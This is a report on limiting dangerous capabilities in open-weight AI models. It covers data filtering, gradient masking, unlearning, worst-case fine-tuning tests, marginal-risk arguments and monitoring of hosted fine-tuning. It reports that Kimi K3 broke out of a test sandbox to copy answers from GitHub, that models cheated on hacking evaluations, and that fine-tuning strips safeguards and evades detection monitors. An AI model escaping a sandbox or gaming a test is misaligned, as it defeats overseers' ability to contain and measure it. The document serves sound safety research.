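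The researchers next simulated an attack by fine-tuning the models on hazardous biology text. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as long as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text did not restore the knowledge either.

This is a large improvement, but the attack took only 17 hours on two GPUs, or about $70 at the same hourly price. Computing costs will not stop anyone who wants to train for longer. O'Brien and colleagues think that finding good training text may be the real obstacle. The WMDP tests and documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and they are fairly harmless stand-ins for the dangerous material. Nobody has measured how much less text an attacker would need if the text were better chosen.

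Open projects have to be careful about publishing both their unfiltered corpus and their filter, because anyone could then run the filter to find the documents it removes. This would save an attacker much of the work of collecting them. O'Brien and colleagues released their models and filtering code but withheld the documents they had removed.

### A filtering example

Suppose a project has 1 trillion tokens of text, of which 0.01 per cent is hazardous. Its filter removes 95 per cent of the hazardous text and 1 per cent of the harmless text.

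**hazardous text = 1 trillion × 0.01% = 100 million tokens**

**hazardous text missed = 100 million × 5% = 5 million tokens**

**harmless text lost = 999.9 billion × 1% ≈ 10 billion tokens**

Less than 1 per cent of the text the filter removes is hazardous. The loss is only 10 billion tokens out of a trillion, but most of the text removed by mistake will be about medicine, microbiology and public health. The model may therefore become noticeably worse at subjects that doctors and researchers need.

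A second stage can recover much of the harmless text that the filter removed. Suppose the project checks everything the filter flagged and restores 90 per cent of the harmless text, along with 2 per cent of the hazardous text by mistake. The harmless loss falls to 1 billion tokens, while the hazardous text in the training set rises from 5 million tokens to 6.9 million. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the extra 1.9 million tokens contain, because a few pages of precise laboratory instructions could matter more than all the rest.

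Real classifiers flag a lot of harmless text. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) put the precision of O'Brien and colleagues' biology classifier at 44 per cent when it catches 98 per cent of hazardous text, which means that more than half of what it flags is harmless.

Larger training sets also need better filters. With 10 trillion tokens and the same percentages, the filter in the example would miss 50 million hazardous tokens. It would have to catch 99.5 per cent of hazardous tokens to miss only 5 million. Shilov and colleagues cite Souly and colleagues' poisoning tests as a warning that a large corpus may not dilute the effect of text a filter misses. However, a model may need more text to learn a dangerous subject than to learn a simple trigger.

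### When the missing facts are in the prompt

Filtering removes knowledge from the model, but a user can supply it again. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers. When they put the relevant abstract in the prompt, the filtered models answered well. An attacker could get the same effect by connecting the model to a search engine.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that in this case the attacker could have read the search results without the model. That is fair when one abstract contains the answer, but less reassuring when a stronger model can find fifty papers, notice which of them conflict and explain the result to a beginner. Their models were far too weak to test that case.

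The same property is useful in a hosted model. A developer could train one filtered model for everyone and connect it to a restricted library of virology papers only for vetted researchers.

### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Filtering training data requires classifying every document, and errors are permanent. In *Gradient Routing* (2024), Cloud and colleagues proposed a method that better tolerates classification errors. The model trains on hazardous text too, but the developer controls which weights that text can change and deletes those weights before release. Roland and colleagues' removable modules follow the same principle.

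Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version called selective gradient masking. They reserve a small part of every layer for the hazardous subject and treat text in three ways.

| Type of text | What happens during training |
|---|---|
| Labelled hazardous | The text changes only the reserved weights |
| Labelled harmless | The model runs with the reserved weights switched off, so it learns to work without them |
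| Unlabelled | The text can change any weight |

At the end, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

This method has an advantage over filtering because the unlabelled text will include some hazardous documents that the developer never identified. Once the reserved weights have specialised in the subject, training on these documents mostly changes those weights, even though the updates are not restricted to them. Deleting the reserved weights then removes much of what the model learned from the unidentified documents.

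To measure this, Shilov and colleagues trained a model of 64 million parameters on children's stories in English and Spanish, using Spanish to stand in for the dangerous subject. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model performed about as well in Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 tokens of it, so the leakage was about 0.7 per cent. With up to 40 per cent of the Spanish unlabelled, leakage stayed between 0.5 and 2 per cent, and it was lower in larger models. At those rates, the 5 million tokens missed in the filtering example would have the same effect as 25,000 to 100,000 tokens.

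In a second, more realistic experiment, the researchers trained a model of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove its knowledge of biology. They compared their masking method with a weak filter, which removed only biology articles, and a strict one, which also removed medicine, chemistry and earth science. The model trained with masking was worse at biology than either filtered model, and it kept some knowledge of the related subjects that the strict filter removed. The researchers then fine-tuned each model until it was as good at biology as a model trained on the unfiltered data.

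| Method | Biology text needed to catch up |
|---|---|
| Selective gradient masking | 92 million tokens |
| Strict filter | 92 million tokens |
| Weak filter | 85 million tokens |
| Unlearning after training (RMU) | 13 million tokens |

Masking made training on general knowledge 5 to 6 per cent less efficient. Pretraining the larger Olmo 3 model cost about $2.3 million at $2 per GPU-hour, so masking would add as much as $140,000 to a similar run, which is a modest cost if the method works at that size.

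Shilov and colleagues' result may not carry over to larger models or truly hazardous subjects. Their model has 254 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the larger Olmo 3 model. It was too weak for tests such as WMDP, so they could only measure how well it predicted biology text. Biology also made up nearly 4 per cent of their training data, probably far more than a truly hazardous subject would. Roland and colleagues' result at 5 billion parameters is still the best evidence that the principle works in larger models. Shilov and colleagues expect their model, like one trained on filtered data, to use dangerous facts that someone puts in the prompt.

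### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Filtering and masking require pretraining a new model, whereas unlearning starts from one that is already trained. Unlearning is therefore much cheaper, and groups that only adapt other people's models can use it too.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), a widely used method, trains the model so that hazardous text produces useless internal signals while other text produces nearly the same signals as before. Circuit breaking adds small sets of weights at several layers to turn the signals for hazardous text at right angles to their original direction, so that later layers can no longer use them.

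These methods appear effective until someone trains the model again. In Shilov and colleagues' test, RMU failed after 50 training steps. In O'Brien and colleagues' experiments, circuit breaking worked about as well as filtering against people who could only send prompts, but it quickly stopped working when the researchers fine-tuned the model on Wikipedia. Newer methods seem to have the same weakness, judging by the one that Jin and colleagues compared with REX in 2026. This is probably because unlearning, like refusal training, mostly blocks access to the knowledge rather than removing it.

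Developers can prepare for this with tamper-resistant training, in which they simulate an attack and adjust the weights so that it fails. O'Brien and colleagues did not test TAR, a well-known version, because it was expensive and hard to get working. Earlier studies had also found that it resisted fine-tuning poorly and made the model less fluent. They instead used a related method, latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal signals to bring out unwanted behaviour and then trains against it. Adding this to circuit breaking gave somewhat better results against certain prompts but about the same results overall.

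The team also tried training the model on falsehoods. They used another language model to rewrite the hazardous documents with errors, then mixed the results into the last phase of pretraining. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even incorrect biology helped them guess.

Circuit breaking works best as an addition to filtering, because filtering can't stop a model from using information supplied in the prompt. Models with circuit breaking failed to answer the hazardous questions even when the prompt included the abstract. But when the researchers fine-tuned a model and also supplied the abstract, no combination of defences worked. Using both methods therefore protects much better against people who only write prompts than against people who can also train the model.

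### Why biology suits filtering better than hacking

Filtering training data reduces only some dangers. When other researchers removed toxic and generally harmful text, the models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that this is because rudeness, or willingness to help with a crime, does not depend on precise facts, so a model can learn it from almost any text. Detailed scientific knowledge comes from relatively few documents, so removing them is more effective.

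Hazardous biology is a good subject for filtering from training data because much of it consists of specific findings about specific organisms, in papers with a distinctive vocabulary. A model can write software or summarise contracts without any of it. Biologists lose the most from this filtering, but a developer can serve them separately.

Hacking is much closer to programming, a skill that customers pay for. To repair a program that fails to check the length of its input, a model has to understand what goes wrong when the input is too long, and an attacker needs the same understanding. Developers can filter tutorials on breaking into systems out of the training data, but removing ordinary code, bug reports and descriptions of security fixes would make the model a worse programmer. Reinforcement learning adds to the problem because a model that practises long programming tasks on simulated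 computers gets better at exploring unfamiliar systems and recovering from errors. It can use these abilities in an attack even if it never trained on a document about hacking.

A developer can therefore hope to release an open model that lacks knowledge of a branch of virology, but can probably only slow the model's progress in hacking.

### Tencent's Hy4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro

Two Chinese companies tried to limit their models' dangerous capabilities before release in the autumn of 2026, shortly after their government proposed export controls on AI tools for cyberattacks.

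Tencent (2026) announced its Hy4 model on 4 November and planned to publish the weights and safety documentation in the following days. Sunil and Baptista report in *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* that the company restricted security training to defensive uses, such as finding and helping to fix software flaws. It left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and testing them for weaknesses.

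Tencent drew the line between finding a flaw and exploiting it. That is sensible, but a model that is good at finding flaws can do a large part of an attacker's work. The company's own security specialists reported no sign that Hy4 posed a higher risk of helping users break into software, and no meaningful help with harmful biology. In relaying the first finding, Sunil and Baptista do not say what Tencent compared Hy4 with. At the time of the announcement, outsiders could not check either finding because they had neither the weights nor the safety report.

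Moonshot AI gave more detail about Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 24 October. The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the company removed hacking material it had found in its reinforcement learning environments and in the text for a middle phase of training. To measure the effect, it also trained a similar version without these precautions. That version scored 90.5 per cent on an internal test of finding and exploiting software flaws, while the released version scored 81.0 per cent.

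The precautions doubled the failure rate, from 9.5 to 19 per cent, but the model still succeeded about four times out of five. It also did better than its predecessor, Kimi K3, according to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*. That fits the view that hacking ability grows with general programming ability. However, these results reveal little about what filtering could do from the start of training. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as a further trained version of Kimi K3, so whatever Kimi K3 had learned about hacking was in the weights before the precautions began.

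Moonshot said it aimed to avoid releasing open weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". A table in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, allows a rough check of whether it met that aim.

| Model | Moonshot's internal test | ExploitBench | ExploitGym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 81.0 | 74.7 | 20.7 |
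| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 85.7 | no score | no score |
| GLM-5.3 | 57.1 | 54.4 | 15.0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (closed) | no score | 91.0 | 34.5 |
| GPT-6 Astra (closed) | no score | 100 | 42.4 |

On the internal test, the precautions lowered the model's score from above DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's to below it, so by that measure the release added little to what people could already download. On the other two tests, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored well above GLM-5.3 but below the leading closed models. The table has no scores for the DeepSeek model on these tests, so it doesn't show whether Kimi K3.1 Pro set a new high for open weights. If the "absolute frontier" includes closed models, a developer can publish a very capable hacking model and still meet the aim.

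Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, pointed out that nobody outside Moonshot could check its figures before the weights were released. Moonshot published them on Hugging Face on 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Outsiders can now measure how well the released model attacks software, as AISI and CAISI did with Kimi K3 within a week of its announcement. To confirm that Moonshot reduced this ability, they would also need to test the unrestricted version, which Moonshot has good reason to keep private. Moonshot could instead let a government testing body examine that version.

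Confirming the reduction would not show how long it lasts. An attacker could try to restore the missing skill with further training, which Moonshot's internal test figures do not cover. The model's weights take up about 5.6 terabytes, according to IT之家, and that size offers some protection for now. As with Kimi K3, though, it does not protect against misuse by a government or a large company.

Ding and Anderson report in Bloomberg that Xiaojian Li, founder of the AI safety company Fangcun AI, considers removing such material a good balance of cost and effect but "not perfect". Of the other Chinese developers they describe, Z.ai warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3, and Alibaba announced its newest Qwen model without releasing the weights. No method removes a model's ability to hack, so warning defenders first may achieve more than another round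 of filtering.

### Comparing the methods

| Method | Cost | Useful ability lost | Tamper resistance | Evidence at large scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Low, part of normal post-training | Some harmless requests refused | Several hundred steps at most | Common in large models, and known to fail |
| Filtering pretraining data | Under 1% of training compute for the classifier | No clear loss outside biology | Up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens | Controlled tests at 6.9 billion parameters |
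| Selective gradient masking | 5–6% more compute | Slight general loss | Equal to strict filtering in one test | 254 million parameters; a related method at 5 billion |
| Unlearning | Low, no new pretraining | Small on standard tests | RMU lasted 50 steps | Circuit breaking tested at 6.9 billion parameters |
| Tamper-resistant training (TAR) | High | Fluency and unrelated abilities | Poor in earlier studies | Models of a billion parameters or more |
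| Removing hacking data after pretraining | Unknown | General coding kept, according to Moonshot | Unknown | 2.8 trillion parameters, measured only by the developer |

The tamper-resistance figures for filtering (305 million tokens) and masking (92 million) come from different models and tests, so they are not evidence that filtering is three times as strong. The two methods were equal in the one direct comparison.

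Filtering pretraining data has the best evidence, though none of it comes from a frontier-scale model that outsiders could examine. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers said they filtered their data, but that none had explained precisely what they removed or how well it worked. A joint filtering project that published its error rates and test results, while keeping the removed documents private, would help other developers decide whether to filter their own data.

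The choice also depends on who holds the weights during training. Masking and unlearning both produce a dangerous model first and a safer one afterwards. That is acceptable if one trusted organisation keeps the first version to itself, but in a run like Covenant-72B every peer keeps a copy, so such a project has to filter its data before training starts.

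## Testing the worst that a shared model could do

Whatever limits a developer has placed on its model, it still needs to know how dangerous others could make it. It can estimate this with a worst-case fine-tuning test, in which it tries, before release, to make its own model as dangerous as possible, as an attacker might. Developers of open-weight models have often relied instead on counting how many harmful requests the finished model refuses, but this measures only the published version, which an attacker can train further.

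### The steps in order

1. Name the harms precisely enough to test. "Misuse in biology" is too vague, but "helping a beginner make a known pathogen" tells testers which skills to measure and whose results to compare.
2. Fix the threshold before anyone sees a score, and write down what will happen if the model crosses it.
3. Train and equip the model to be as dangerous as possible. The testers assume an attacker with a certain skill and budget, then give the model whatever training, software and computing time that attacker could provide. This creates the very model the developer fears, so one organisation should keep it on secure machines and not pass it to partners.
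4. Compare the result with models people can already download, and with human experts if possible. Ideally, the testers put the same effort into the other models.
5. Ask outsiders to review the plan while it can still change, and to run some tests themselves.
6. Decide whether to publish the weights, change the model and test again, or offer only hosted access.

A thorough test can cost more than training the model. A university group that spends $61,000 training a model like Comma can't spend millions testing it. But if ordinary tests show the model is far weaker than others people can download, attackers have little reason to choose it, and a short test is probably enough.

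### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight models under the name gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tested a nearly finished version of the larger model before release, focusing on biological and cyber harms. OpenAI also tracks whether models can improve themselves, but the team left this out because gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and a little extra training was unlikely to change that.

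OpenAI's safety rules already defined a "High" level of capability. In biology, a model reaches it if it gives beginners meaningful help in making known biological threats, beyond what they could get elsewhere. The definition includes no test score, so the team used as its yardstick o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High in both fields.

The imagined attacker was skilled and had a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but could not build a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The team used OpenAI's own best training methods, so it tested what an attacker with a leading company's expertise could do. It first produced a version that refused almost no unsafe requests and was about as capable as the original. It then used reinforcement learning to make one version better at biology and another better at hacking.

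For biology, the team trained the model on questions from public and in-house collections and trained it to use a web browser better. They compared it with o3 and three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking.

| Biology test | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that textbooks leave out | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding mistakes in laboratory protocols | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
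| Long answers on creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Solving problems with unpublished protocols | Worse | Clearly better |

The test with long answers shows that refusal rates are a poor guide to what a shared model could do. The ordinary gpt-oss model scored zero because it refused every question, while the retrained version beat the human expert score of about 20 per cent. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols, even after extra training on that skill.

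The team trained the model to hack using 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a player exploits a flaw to find a hidden piece of text. The model could run commands on a simulated computer and search the web, but the team blocked sites that contained solutions. On professional-level challenges held back from training, its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. Neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss could complete an attack on the five simulated networks without hints.

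Wallace and colleagues think the training made little difference because gpt-oss had never refused the hacking tasks. Its failures were also mostly general, such as wasting time on slow commands or abandoning a promising approach. They tried other ways to improve its score, but none added more than four percentage points. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three-quarters of the professional ones. Someone searching public code for flaws on their own machine could make that many attempts unnoticed, but someone attacking a live network probably couldn't.

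The team concluded that gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities of open models but would not substantially advance them. The comparison made gpt-oss look more dangerous relative to other open models than it was, because the team did not give those models the same malicious training. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* says that the results contributed to the decision to publish the model.

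The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, worked with OpenAI on four more tests, in which the retrained model did about as well as o3 on average. Customers could use o3 only on OpenAI's servers, where the company could monitor for misuse. Publishing gpt-oss gave everyone the means to get similar help in biology without that monitoring.

Wallace and colleagues thank SecureBio, METR and the researcher Daniel Kang for their feedback but don't say what changed as a result. OpenAI reports in its model card for gpt-oss, published the same month, that these reviewers made 22 recommendations and that it acted on 11 of them.

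### What other developers have tested

Developers have published less about some later open-weight releases. Z.ai reported no results of its own on hacking or safeguards for GLM-5.2, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Moonshot AI's comparison of two versions of Kimi K3.1 Pro did not measure what an attacker could put back.

Z.ai took more care with its next model, GLM-5.3. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls.

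The warnings that Z.ai gave organisations with vulnerable systems were probably the most useful part of the review, because further training can undo any safety controls inside the weights. But two weeks is very little time to fix software and distribute the repairs. Testing and strengthening the controls also doesn't show what the model can do after someone has defeated them, which a worst-case fine-tuning test would measure.

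### Outside tests of GLM-5.2

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers. One of its tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the software that runs web-page code in Chrome, along with the fix for each. The score depends on how far the model gets towards taking control of the program. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4 per cent, compared with 38.1 for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 57.2 for its Mythos Preview.

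Yet Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that two security firms, Graphistry and Semgrep, found GLM-5.2 level with leading American models. These results may be compatible with ExploitBench's, because the firms tested how well models investigate attacks and find flaws, whereas ExploitBench gives the model a flaw and tests whether it can exploit it. An open model may have caught up in one kind of task but not the other, so a developer needs to test both.

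Testers also disagreed about GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused none of the hacking tasks set by SaferAI, a non-profit, and none of SaferAI's biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

CAISI's results were more mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests but none of ten ExploitBench tasks. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, though fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the biology answers were correct. It left the model's own refusals in place throughout, so it describes these results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

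### Outside tests of Kimi K3

AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, before Moonshot published the weights. NIST says Moonshot's hosting of the model limited which tests they could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability relies on ExploitBench alone. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on that test and GLM-5.2 scored 24. Two weeks earlier, CAISI had reported 21.4 for GLM-5.2, which suggests that differences of a few points mean little. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, making the program run any code the attacker chooses. The most capable models did so on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

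Kimi K3 got only about halfway through the 32-step simulated attack on average, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. That matters to an attacker who can keep trying. If the true chance is one in ten and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts is:

**1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65 per cent**

A single success is weak evidence of how often Kimi K3 would succeed, and the test did not penalise attempts that set off alarms. Still, AISI and CAISI concluded that the model could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it a way in. AISI had intended to test it again after Moonshot published the weights, but had listed no later test on its blog by late November.

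In August, Kimi K3 was in the news for breaking out of a test environment. The American company Frontier Security ran the test using Inspect, AISI's free testing tool. eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* explains that the network settings allowed some internet connections, including to GitHub. Some reports linked the breakout to AISI because the environment used its software. The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshots AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*, for example, says that AISI developed the environment. AISI replied that people who use Inspect are responsible for its settings.

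Kimi K3 found the answers to the test on GitHub, downloaded them and read the solution, according to The Next Web's *China's Kimi K3 broke out of its test sandbox* (2026). It did not attack anyone. The incident is evidence that the test environment was poorly sealed and that the model will take shortcuts, but not that it has unusual hacking skill.

Such shortcuts can also make a model look more capable than it is, because it gets credit for a task it did not really solve. OpenAI had blocked websites with solutions for this reason. AISI found such cheating in all its evaluations of hacking ability. Testers therefore need to read what the model did as well as count its successes.

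### Anthropic's warning about GLM-5.3

In a report published in late September 2026, Anthropic called GLM-5.3 a major cyberattack risk because anyone can download and modify it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an MIT Technology Review article, notes the large commercial interests in the wider dispute over open models. Anthropic sells hosted access to competing models, so it gains if customers or governments turn against GLM-5.3.

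That is a good reason to want independent tests, but not to dismiss the warning. Z.ai had itself said in August that the model was good enough at hacking to justify a delay. The companies seem to agree that GLM-5.3 is dangerous in some hands and to disagree about whether its weights should therefore have stayed private. Anthropic has also tested open-weight models on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks. Its *Frontier Red Team* places them behind the best closed models but says they are often still capable enough to be concerning.

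The way Z.ai made GLM-5.3 is worrying too. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 and that every gain came from post-training. In the scores IT之家 published for Kimi K3.1 Pro and its rivals, GLM-5.3 got 54.4 per cent on ExploitBench, more than twice what CAISI and AISI measured for GLM-5.2. The testers may have used different settings, but that is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

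GLM-5.2's weights were already public by then, so anyone with Z.ai's data and skill could have tried to improve them in a similar way, though few attackers have either. But OpenAI's finding that extra training barely improved gpt-oss's hacking ability clearly doesn't apply to every model, so a developer has to repeat the test for each new one.

### Why a test can miss what a model can do

Testers may not try hard enough. AISI says it probably underestimated open models slightly, because it did not look for settings that would improve their scores. It has also found that evaluations usually limit how much computing a model can use on a task, and that raising the limit changes the result. An attacker who cares about a single target can use far more computing on it than a tester with 70 tasks to run.

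Better tools may also appear after release. Wallace and colleagues gave gpt-oss only simple tools and acknowledge that more elaborate software, such as a system that divides work among several agents, might have raised its scores. In June 2025, Anthropic reported that models with no special training in hacking could carry out multistage attacks on networks of dozens of computers, provided they had a new toolkit. So a model that fails every simulated network today might succeed next year with the same weights. By then the developer can't withdraw the weights, which is a reason to set the threshold well below the unacceptable level.

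Attackers can also combine models. *DeepSeek v4 thinks different* describes tests of breaking into simulated systems in which DeepSeek V4 Pro noticeably advanced what open models could do when combined with GLM-5.1, but not when used alone. A developer that tests only its own model will miss such gains, so it should also test the model together with the best ones already available.

A model tested only through a hosted service may look safer than its weights are, because the service may filter requests or limit how long the model can work. Testers also can't run a worst-case fine-tuning test without the weights. CAISI avoided hosted versions of GLM-5.2 partly because they might have given different results, especially on safeguards. A joint project can solve this by letting outside testers work with the weights on its computing centre's machines before release. The testers can then retrain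 the model without taking a copy away.

### Marginal risk and its critics

Even a good test leaves the question of how much risk is too much. Many developers answer by looking at marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do:

**marginal risk = risk with the release − risk without it**

OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier models because the company can do little about misuse once the weights are public. The reasoning is sound, though limited, since withholding a model protects hardly anyone if criminals can already download an equally capable one.

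But each release also adds to what people can already do, so the next developer compares its model with a higher level of risk. Suppose a measure of risk stands at 100, five developers publish models one after another, and each model raises the current level by 10 per cent.

| Release | Risk before | Risk after | Total rise since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 110 | 10% |
| Second | 110 | 121 | 21% |
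| Third | 121 | 133.1 | 33% |
| Fourth | 133.1 | 146.4 | 46% |
| Fifth | 146.4 | 161.1 | 61% |

The total is more than five times 10 per cent because each rise builds on the earlier ones:

**1.1⁵ ≈ 1.61**

If every developer refuses to add more than 15 per cent, all five models pass. Yet together they raise the risk by 61 per cent, which perhaps none of the developers would have accepted in a single release. Wallace and colleagues themselves warn that a series of releases could reach a dangerous level of risk without a clear jump in any one of them, so they say developers should also consider the absolute level.

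Something similar may already have happened with ExploitBench, though in larger steps. In the tests described here, the best score for an open model rose from 24 per cent for GLM-5.2 in June 2026 to 32 for Kimi K3, 54.4 for GLM-5.3 and 74.7 for Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights came out in November. The score roughly tripled in five months, but no single release doubled it. The exact rise is uncertain because the last two figures come from a different source from the first two.

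The universities and their partners in the earlier charter example would have the same problem. Their limit was two more successful attacks than the best existing open model could carry out, so any new open model that could carry out more attacks would raise it.

A comparison of scores can also miss changes that matter to an attacker. Kimi K3 takes up terabytes, so few criminals can run it. A model that fitted on a laptop and had the same score would appear to add nothing, although it would give many more people the same ability. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they compared only scores, and that models may also differ in how easy they are to run and retrain.

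Risk depends on a model's safeguards as well as its capability. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos said about the GLM-5.2 results that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk." A criminal may get more help from a weaker model that never refuses than from a stronger one that does, so a developer shouldn't treat a well-guarded closed model as already available to criminals.

It is also hard to tell what would have happened if a model had not been released. Ding and Anderson report that, according to the security company CrowdStrike, hackers used DeepSeek's model to attack organisations in 14 countries. DeepSeek's marginal contribution depends on what the hackers would have done without it, which neither the number of victims nor a test score shows. The contribution was small if they would have used another open model, and large if they would have had to do the work by hand.

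Developers can keep the useful part of the idea by setting two limits, one on what a release adds beyond the best open model available at the time and one on the total rise since a fixed date. With a total limit of 50 per cent in the example, the first four models pass and the fifth fails.

The fifth developer could fairly complain that it added no more than the others. It could also argue that a rival will publish an equally capable model anyway, in which case withholding its own would only delay the risk. A limit on the total therefore works best if the leading open developers adopt the same one and measure it with the same tests. A developer acting alone can still use the limit as a signal to warn defenders and give them the model first.

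## Setting the terms of access and keeping control after release

Once a developer has its test results, it has to decide what kind of access to give. That choice determines how much power it keeps to decide who gets the model, limit what the model can do, see how people use it and withdraw it.

### Hosted use

In hosted use, a customer sends text to the developer's servers and gets an answer back. An outside company can therefore build a product, such as a tutoring program or a tool for searching contracts, without owning a GPU. It adapts the model by writing instructions and attaching documents, which the server adds to each conversation. Hunter, in *Releasing the Source Code of Language Models via Conversational Access*, suggests starting with this kind of limited customisation and letting users change more as safeguards improve. But the instructions and documents are hard to keep secret.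 Hunter cites a study in which over 97 per cent of customised versions of ChatGPT revealed their instructions or files when prompted.

The developer keeps all four powers, and its contract describes how it may use them. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* allow customers to use its models only in supported regions and within its usage policy. Thinking Machines' *TML Free Research API Tier Terms of Service* forbid customers to fine-tune the company's hosted models or obtain their weights, and let the company remove any model at any time.

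Anyone who builds on a hosted model depends on its owner. Hunter concedes that critics may see only an illusion of shared power, because people keep access only as long as the company approves of their behaviour. A government can also use the company's power to withdraw a model. After the American export-control directive of June 2026, Anthropic needed official approval before it could restore its Mythos 5 model to some American organisations.

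### Hosted fine-tuning

A small team can train a very large model without owning a cluster if another company does the computing. The documentation for Thinking Machines' *Tinker*, a service of this kind, offers open-weight models from 1 billion to more than a trillion parameters. The customer's program runs on an ordinary computer and sends commands to Tinker:

1. The program sends a batch of examples and specifies the loss that training should reduce.
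2. Tinker runs the examples through the model and calculates how the weights should change.
3. When the program tells it to, Tinker makes the change.
4. The program requests sample answers from the altered model, and the customer uses them to decide what to train on next.
5. The customer saves the trained weights and can download them.

Tinker uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights alone and trains a small addition to them, called an adapter. For each grid of weights, the adapter consists of two thin grids, A and B, whose product has the same shape as the original:

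**adapted weights = original weights + B × A**

Tinker's default rank is 32, which means that B has 32 columns and A has 32 rows. For an original grid of 4,096 by 4,096, the numbers are:

**original weights: 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216**

**trained weights: 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144, or about 1.6 per cent**

Many customers can share one copy of the original model because only their adapters differ, which saves hardware (SiliconANGLE, 2025). University of Virginia's *A Lesson Module for Graduate AI Agents Course* suggests, as a rule of thumb, that an adapter should have at least as many weights as there are tokens in the answers it trains on. An adapter with 100 million weights would suit up to about 100 million tokens of answers. That is enough to teach a model the conventions of tax law, but tiny compared with the trillions of tokens used in pretraining. Hosted fine-tuning therefore lets more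 people post-train models, but not pretrain them.

Every example and every sampled answer passes through Tinker's computers, so Thinking Machines can inspect them. The customer can keep the program that scores the answers on its own machine, which makes the purpose of a job harder to judge. Thinking Machines' *Service Terms of Use* (2026) allow the company to monitor customers but do not require it to. The company may delete customers' content, and may suspend customers immediately if they pose a security risk or break its rules. It promises not to train its own models on their data. The terms also forbid uploading legally protected information, including health information, so a hospital could not use the standard service for patient records.

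Monitoring only helps if the company can recognise a harmful job. In *Detecting adversarial fine-tuning* (2025), researchers tested an AI agent that examined the training data and compared the model before and after training. They used eight kinds of attack that basic content filters could not detect. The agent caught 56.2 per cent of the harmful jobs while wrongly flagging 1 per cent of the harmless ones. If 10 out of 10,000 jobs are harmful, that means:

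**harmful jobs caught: 10 × 56.2% ≈ 6**

**harmless jobs flagged: 9,990 × 1% ≈ 100**

Staff would have to review about 106 jobs to find six attackers, and another four would get through. A real service might also produce more false alarms, because the researchers used only five harmless models. The agent had particular trouble with customers who weakened a model's safeguards by accident.

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* argues that hosted fine-tuning carries less risk than publishing weights because the provider can monitor use, maintain safeguards and revoke access. This holds only while the trained weights stay on the provider's servers. Customers may download their versions of the open models on Tinker, after which the company can't see what they do with them. Downloading versions of the company's own models requires its written agreement. When a contract ends, the customer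 normally has 30 days to collect its files. A customer that broke the rules loses this right but may already have a copy.

Anyone can download these open models elsewhere, so Thinking Machines controls only the computing power it provides. It can refuse to train a model for someone, but this is a serious obstacle only for people without their own GPUs.

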